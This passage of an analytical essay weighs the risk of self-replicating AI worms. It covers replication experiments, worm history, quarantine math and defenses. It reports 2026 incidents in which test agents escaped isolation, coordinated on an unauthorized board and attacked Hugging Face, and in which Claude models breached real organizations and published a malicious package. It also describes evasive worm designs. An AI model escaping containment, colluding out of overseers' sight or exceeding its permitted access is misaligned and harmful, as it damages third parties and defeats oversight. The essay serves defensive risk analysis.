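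The forecast assumes that a small model with GLM-5.2's general score would also match it at this task. GLM-5.2 is about 25 times the size of the largest model the forecast covers, and a smaller model may contain less information about obscure devices even if its reasoning is as good. But the Palisade tests show that small models can improve quickly. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size did so in four of 31. Qwen3.6-27B, which is smaller still, did better than a model more than four times its size.

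Even if the forecast is right, it covers only the sequence Anthropic tested, with access left open, and does not mean that a worm could reach millions of real devices by then. Anthropic expects such a worm to spread slowly, with infections doubling over days, according to Scripps News. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) points out that the experiments also did not show replication through commercial data centers. The October study does not come close to demonstrating what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested in September, that within a year or less AI might hijack "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet.

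Canal told Engadget that he would have started to worry around the summer of 2027, but added that Anthropic might know more than he does. The two dates are only about six months apart, and both are judgments by people who work in the industry.

### Is it really a worm?

Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who helped measure both Blaster and Mirai, expects self-replicating models to appear, but he told Engadget that Anthropic's study had not demonstrated one. The break-in was trivial, and the model was split across devices instead of copying itself whole to each. "It's not full propagation," he said. He thinks a real AI botnet would work more like a dropper, a small program that gains a foothold on a device and then takes instructions from elsewhere. A Tom's Hardware article describes a similar hypothetical design, with ordinary code for routine work and a model for unexpected situations.

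His point about copying is correct for Anthropic's network test, in which GLM-5.2 never moved. It does not apply to the Palisade chain, where each new machine received the full model, harness and prompt, or to the machines with GPUs in the Toronto test. His objection that the break-ins were easy is fair for all three studies, but weakest for the Toronto one, which used many different weaknesses. Easy targets are also realistic, since Kimwolf showed that millions of badly protected boxes exist.

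Bailey also argued that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to change its code and behavior, as some worms do to avoid recognition. That requirement seems too strict, because the Toronto worm devised a different attack for each machine without retraining. Its model files did stay the same, however, and a scanner could look for those.

He thinks the main change is that AI could do work that people had to do before. With Mirai, a person had to prepare a version for each type of processor. Having AI do this would "change the economics between attackers and defenders" without making new kinds of attack possible. Qwen3.5-9B's success on eight of nine types of hardware is some evidence for this, although Bailey did not find the demonstration compelling.

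Bruce Schneier also told Scripps News that AI brings no new or scarier risk, but can act at unprecedented speed and scale. He may well be right about finding and exploiting weaknesses, but in measurements so far, AI has spread slowly and to few machines. The Toronto worm took five days to reach about 16 machines, while Slammer infected 75,000 in its first half-hour.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject. It filed to sell shares to the public soon after publishing the study, and Engadget notes that AI companies have used warnings about their products as marketing. Canal thought the company was more likely worried about reckless competitors. The motive matters more for the forecast than for the measurements, which anyone with 15 television boxes can check.

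### Unplanned break-ins in 2026

In all of these experiments, somebody told the agent to spread. During 2026, agents also broke into real organizations without anyone intending it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the case in "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scoring them.

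These numbers refer to agents taking part in OpenAI's test, not copies that the agents had made of themselves on other machines. The attack grew because agents that were already running shared information and joined in. It spread more like a prompt passing between assistants than a worm passing between computers, although no outsider had planted the idea. One careless test can involve hundreds of agents without any self-replication if somebody starts them all at once.

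Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no Internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that OpenAI's agents had used a previously unknown security hole to get online, whereas Claude did not need one.

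In one incident, a Claude model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026). It was a program that Claude had written, not a copy of Claude, and the number of systems that ran it is not evidence that it copied itself as Shai-Hulud did.

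Anthropic later found a fourth incident and widened its search to about 481 million records of its models' activity. An automatic check flagged 9.2 million records that showed signs of Internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring about the frequency of such break-ins, and searching internal records avoids the bias of counting only cases that became public. But the search covered only one company's tests, and Anthropic relied on its own model to judge most of the flagged records.

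The closest case to unplanned self-replication happened on a single virtual machine. Anthropic gave three groups of Claude agents the conflicting jobs of rewriting the same software in different programming languages, without telling them about one another. Within four hours the agents had created self-replicating malware to use against their rivals, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026). Nobody had asked them to, and the malware copied only itself, not the agents or their model. On a connected network, ordinary code of this kind could have spread much faster than any AI worm tested so far.

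## Is the record of worms a guide to careless use of AI agents?

The record of worms is a good guide to whether somebody will release a harmful AI agent, but a weaker one to how far that agent will spread. When thousands of people can release something, a few will almost certainly be careless or malicious. In the past, the harm that followed depended mainly on how many machines were vulnerable and how soon people protected or cleaned them, and AI agents could change both.

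### The least careful actor

Suppose n people are able to release something, and each does so in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that everyone refrains is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of 10,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing a self-propagating program in a given year, the chance of at least one release that year is about 63%. The expected number of releases is 10,000 × 1/10,000, or one a year. To reduce the chance of a release to 5%, each person would have to become about 20 times less likely to release one.

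Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, apply a version of this formula to groups of attackers, each with its own probability. They estimate that there are about one million hobbyist hackers, and that the chance that at least one of them would be willing to release a data-destroying worm in a given year, if able to, is 99%. The median estimate is 90% among four security experts and 99% among 13 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. With a million hobbyists, a 99% chance requires only about one in 220,000 to be willing.

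The argument is much weaker for small groups. When asked the same question about teams of ten experienced hackers, respondents answered 4%, 60% and 90%. There are far fewer such teams, so the answer depends on what they want, and the respondents disagreed about that.

Some people are far more reckless than others, which makes a release more likely. If one person in 10,000 is certain to release something and the rest never would, the average p is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a release is 100%.

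The assumption of independence is less accurate for AI agents than for worm authors, because many people run agents on the same few models with the same default settings. Suppose a popular agent is safe for everybody in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a faulty update gives each of its 10,000 users a 1 in 1,000 chance of a release. The average p is again 1 in 10,000. The chance of any release in a given year falls to about 10%, but the bad year produces roughly ten releases.

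Halstead and Righetti asked about deliberate attacks. Morris and Kamkar also chose to release their worms, even if they misjudged the result. Someone can give an agent a vague task and too much access without choosing to release anything, so p could be higher for agents than it was for worms, though nobody has measured it.

### Release and reach

Most releases stay small. If q is the chance that a release becomes a large outbreak, the chance of at least one large outbreak in a year is 1 − (1 − p × q)^n. In the example with 10,000 people, a q of 1 in 100 reduces the yearly chance from 63% to about 1%.

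In the 1990s, q was probably smaller than that. Antivirus companies had identified more than 53,000 viruses by May 2000. Only two of them, Melissa and ILOVEYOU, are on a list of 17 major worms that Halstead and Righetti adapted from a dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. The list depends on unverifiable damage claims, but even if 50 more viruses belonged on it, only about one virus in 1,000 would have spread widely.

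Thirteen of the 17 worms date from 1999 to 2004, and the other four are more recent. The decline probably happened because writing a successful worm became harder, not because reckless people disappeared. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates that the average piece of malicious software took about one person-month to write in 2000 and ten in 2018. ILOVEYOU took about two weeks. They also report that the share of Windows XP users who were up to date rose from 5% to 90% when Microsoft made automatic updates the default. These changes reduced q without making anyone more careful.

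But q can also rise suddenly for everyone. The last two worms on the list, WannaCry and NotPetya, appeared within eleven weeks of the leak of attack code from the US National Security Agency. States probably released both, so they are weak evidence of what hobbyists want, but they do suggest that good attack code was the scarce resource. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" for such code, which takes over widely used software remotely, with extensive rights and without any action by the victim.

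Halstead and Righetti's survey asked what would happen if freely available AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write an elite exploit within three months. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, though only 21 people took part in that round. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti think both dates now look too late, because Anthropic's Mythos model, which appeared after the main survey, was much better at writing exploits.

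Careless users of AI agents therefore matter most if AI raises q. AI could do so by producing elite exploits or by combining many ordinary weaknesses, as the Toronto worm did.

### Fixed worms and AI agents compared

A worm with fixed code does what its author programmed into it before release. The table lists six ways an AI agent can differ, and how each affects the defenses people developed against worms.

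| Feature of an AI agent | Defense that still works | Defense that weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts to each target | Separating networks | Using unusual software |
| Does not depend on one flaw | Keeping everything patched | An emergency patch for one hole |
| Needs large files and much computing power | Monitoring traffic and processor use | Scanning each device for the whole program |
| Spreads slowly | Quarantine and cleaning by hand | Noticing an outbreak by its disruption |
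| May run without a provider's account | Cancelling stolen accounts | Seizing a central server |
| Can choose its own actions | Backups and limited permissions | Studying one copy to predict the others |

Seven US agencies largely escaped ILOVEYOU because they used mail software other than Outlook. Such differences in software are less likely to protect against an agent that devises an attack for each machine. The agent still cannot attack a machine it cannot reach, so separating networks works as well as before. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Trevor Horwitz, security chief at TrustNet, argued that real company networks are messy and would be harder to spread through than a laboratory. Mike Wilkes, security chief at Aikido Security, worried about that mess because large companies accumulate old systems and forgotten devices.

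Patching a single flaw does less to stop an AI agent that can exploit many flaws than a worm that depends on one. Suppose that ten common flaws each affect 10% of machines, independently. A worm that exploits one of them can infect 10% of machines, and patching that flaw everywhere reduces this to zero. An agent that can exploit all ten can infect 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, and patching one flaw everywhere only reduces this to 61%. Real agents often fail to exploit a flaw they have found, so 65% is an upper limit. Owners who fix every flaw are still safe from known attacks, but they have less time to do it. In six major outbreaks from 2001 to 2017, owners had between 17 and 185 days to install the patch, whereas Guan and colleagues write that an AI worm could exploit a flaw within days of its publication.

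The Slammer worm was 404 bytes long. The model in one of the Palisade tests took up about 119 gigabytes, nearly 300 million times as much, and would take about 13 hours to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. Tom's Hardware argues that this much traffic would make a program that copies its own model weights very easy to detect. According to Scripps News, Anthropic suggests that Internet providers look for signs such as multi-gigabyte downloads to streaming boxes. But streaming boxes routinely download gigabytes of video, so providers would have to check where the data came from. The Toronto worm also put its model only on machines with a GPU, so a scan of an infected camera would find only the small harness.

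People have time to respond to a worm that spreads slowly, which they did not have with Slammer. TechRadar reports Anthropic's view that an AI worm must trade stealth against speed, because faster copying produces more suspicious traffic. The same trade-off also helps a slow worm avoid detection. The Morris worm revealed itself by overloading machines, which an agent that used little of a machine's capacity would not do.

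A provider can cut off an agent that uses a commercial model through a stolen account, much as police cut a botnet off from its command server. It can't cut off an agent that runs its own open-weight model. Schneier told Scripps News that a runaway AI can always be stopped by turning off the power. That is true of any single device, but getting every owner to act is a problem that predates AI. Conficker survived for years without a command server because so many owners of infected machines did nothing.

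The Morris worm behaved the same way everywhere, so teams at MIT and Berkeley could learn nearly everything about it from the copies they had. By contrast, an AI agent with a goal may delete files on one machine and steal passwords on the next, depending on what seems useful. Nobody intended OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, but they did so when they were supposed to be taking an internal test. Backups and restricted permissions limit the damage whatever the agent decides to do.

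*Personality Self-Replicators* adds that agents whose defining text files change as they copy themselves could evolve, with the best spreaders becoming more common. The AgentWorm tests give some reason to doubt this. The infection could pass through up to five agents, but it weakened as it spread, mainly because the models reworded the text. Those chains were too short to show what selection would do among thousands of copies.

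### Can quarantine stop a slow replicator?

In the randomized trial with Mirai customers, 92% of the quarantined group were clean after 14 days. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that this result gives defenders something to build on against an AI worm. If infections disappear at a constant rate r, the share left after 14 days is e^(−14r). Setting this equal to 8% gives

r = ln(12.5) / 14 ≈ 0.18 per day.

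An outbreak shrinks if its growth rate before removals, ln 2 divided by the doubling time, is below the removal rate r. At r = 0.18 per day, quarantine would therefore shrink any outbreak with a doubling time longer than 0.69 / 0.18 days, or a little under four days.

In the group that received no notice, 74% were clean after 14 days, a cleanup rate of about 0.10 per day, which puts the threshold at about seven days. Quarantine therefore helps most against replicators that double every four to seven days. Anthropic estimates that a model running on cheap television boxes would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a copy for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger. The table applies both rates to these estimates, assuming that each copy produces another in that time and finds new targets without delay.

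| Time to make one copy | Without notice | With quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | Doubles every 1.4 days | Doubles every 1.7 days |
| 51 hours | Doubles every 3.0 days | Doubles every 4.8 days |
| 71 hours | Doubles every 5.0 days | Doubles every 13 days |
| 150 hours | Doubles every 47 days | Halves every 10 days |

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes the company's expectation of "a doubling time of days". Whether quarantine works would depend on whether that means two days or six. Quarantine would have been hopeless against the original Mirai, which doubled every 76 minutes in its early hours, according to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, and removal would have had to be more than 70 times as fast.

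A constant rate is also a simplification. Half of the quarantined customers were clean within 26 hours, much sooner than a rate of 0.18 implies, while a few stayed infected for weeks. A rate based on the median would put the threshold at about one day. But the devices that stay infected longest have the most opportunities to infect others, so four days is the safer figure.

The most important assumption is that every Internet provider takes part and finds every infection immediately. At the trial's rates, an infection lasts 5.5 days on average with quarantine and 10.4 days without. If half of the infected devices belong to customers of participating providers, the average is 8 days and the threshold rises to 5.5 days. If providers find only one infection in ten, the threshold is 6.9 days, which is hardly better than having no quarantine.

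Full participation seems unlikely at present. KrebsOnSecurity's *DDoS Botnet Aisuru Blankets US ISPs in Record DDoS* (2025) reported that Aisuru had about 300,000 devices and drew most of its attack traffic from customers of American internet providers such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon. These companies may have acted, but they evidently did not clear the infections fast enough to disable the botnet.

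The calculation also assumes that cleaned devices are not infected again. In the laboratory, Mirai reinfected most cleaned devices in under an hour. An AI agent could find another way into a device whose owner had fixed only one weakness. Many Mirai infections probably ended because someone switched the device off. If an AI worm survived restarts, and quarantine contributed only the difference between the two measured rates, the threshold would be about eight days.

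### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to adopt new methods. They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by controlling the model, because a request for an e-mail usually contains no sign of whether the e-mail is for marketing or fraud. They would therefore rely mainly on defenses outside the model, such as mail filters and secure software.

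The history of worms supports much of this. Hobbyist outbreaks became rare after filters, firewalls and automatic updates improved, even though nobody had found a way to keep programming tools from reckless people. Michael Bailey, who studied Mirai, told Engadget that the right response to AI worms is much like what security staff have long done, and that even misbehaving agents will struggle against well-protected devices.

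Slow adoption may hold defenders back more than attackers. A hospital has to test a new security tool before using it, while someone running an agent at home needs nobody's approval. Horwitz expects attackers to first use AI for parts of their work, such as finding targets and writing deceptive messages, and expects fully autonomous worms to take longer. The delay would give defenders more time, but AI would make ordinary attacks more effective in the meantime.

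Defenders can use AI too. Anthropic says it wants to give defenders its most powerful tools first, and is extending its security program, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organizations in more than fifteen countries. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about giving vetted defenders access to a model four months before its public release. The median respondents expected this to reduce the risk from worms, but several doubted that four months would be enough.

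Finding a flaw sooner protects a machine only once somebody installs the patch. Conficker infections peaked two years after Microsoft had fixed the flaw the worm exploited. Automatic updates have made this delay much less serious for phones and personal computers, but they do little for cheap household devices. Schneier told Scripps News that many of these devices cannot be patched, and that the only way to fix a home router may be to throw it away and buy another. Defensive AI will therefore probably help most where security is already good.

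The weak hardware of household devices is another reason for optimism. According to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026), Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's study and was unimpressed by a small model running on cheap televisions. Two million such devices would match only about 40 data-center GPUs. But a worm's owner does not pay for the victims' machines, so even very inefficient computing may be worth having. AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that the researchers expect household devices to become more powerful and capable models to become smaller. If so, weak hardware will protect people less each year.

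One reason to worry is that most past payloads were mild because the people who wrote them chose to make them mild. Only four of the 17 major worms on Halstead and Righetti's list damaged data. They estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have caused about $100 billion in damage, ten times what NotPetya did. Most people still have no reason to want such destruction, but a few among a million hobbyists probably do, and a lack of ability seems to be the main thing that has stopped them since 2004. A careless user's agent might also cause damage that nobody wanted.

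Society also depends more on computers than it did when Slammer and Sasser appeared. Dispatchers and coastguards were able to work on paper for a few hours. That would be harder for many services today, although organizations have also improved their backups. Nobody seems to have measured which change matters more, so the short failures of 2003 and 2004 are weak evidence of how long the next ones would last.

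Some people worry that an AI worm could spread slowly and infect a great many devices before anyone noticed. This is less likely if the worm copies its model to every device, because that creates heavy traffic. It is easier to imagine if the worm leaves a small harness on most devices and keeps its model on a few. Even then, each copy has to attack other machines to spread, and researchers run honeypots and network telescopes to catch such attempts. Botnets like Kimwolf were discovered, but they had infected millions of devices by the time anyone stopped them.

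### Laboratories and hobbyists

The most serious known agent incidents of 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, not from hobbyists. Both companies employ safety researchers and had tried to isolate their tests, so they were not the least careful people running agents. But they had the most capable models and gave them hacking tasks, and OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents at once.

The formula for the least careful actor counts releases without weighting them by harm. Five laboratories that each have a 1 in 5 chance of an incident per year average one a year, like the 10,000 people in the first example, and have a similar chance of at least one (67%). If a laboratory's incident does 100 times as much harm as a hobbyist's, the laboratories account for almost all the expected damage, and restricting what hobbyists can run would do little to reduce it.

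This comparison may exaggerate the laboratories' share, because they keep detailed records and have published what they found. Even they can miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. In August it discovered that this search had missed some tests with Internet access, and it then found a fourth break-in, from January 2026. A hobbyist whose agent broke into a stranger's computer might have no transcript to search and no reason to report it.

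Varun Chandrasekaran, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told AFP that the biggest current threat is criminals who use AI to improve their attacks, rather than laboratories or runaway agents. Worms are a partial precedent, since botnets run for profit did steady harm long after hobbyist outbreaks became rare.

The laboratories' lead over everyone else may not last. Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would let many more people write elite exploits. Weaker models may also be more dangerous than they seem. Guan and colleagues note that earlier researchers had dismissed small models as incapable of serious attacks. Guan's team found that their model reasoned well enough but lacked technical knowledge, such as the exact form of a command, which the harness could supply. A safety test of a small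 model alone could therefore miss much of what a hobbyist could do with the model and a good harness.
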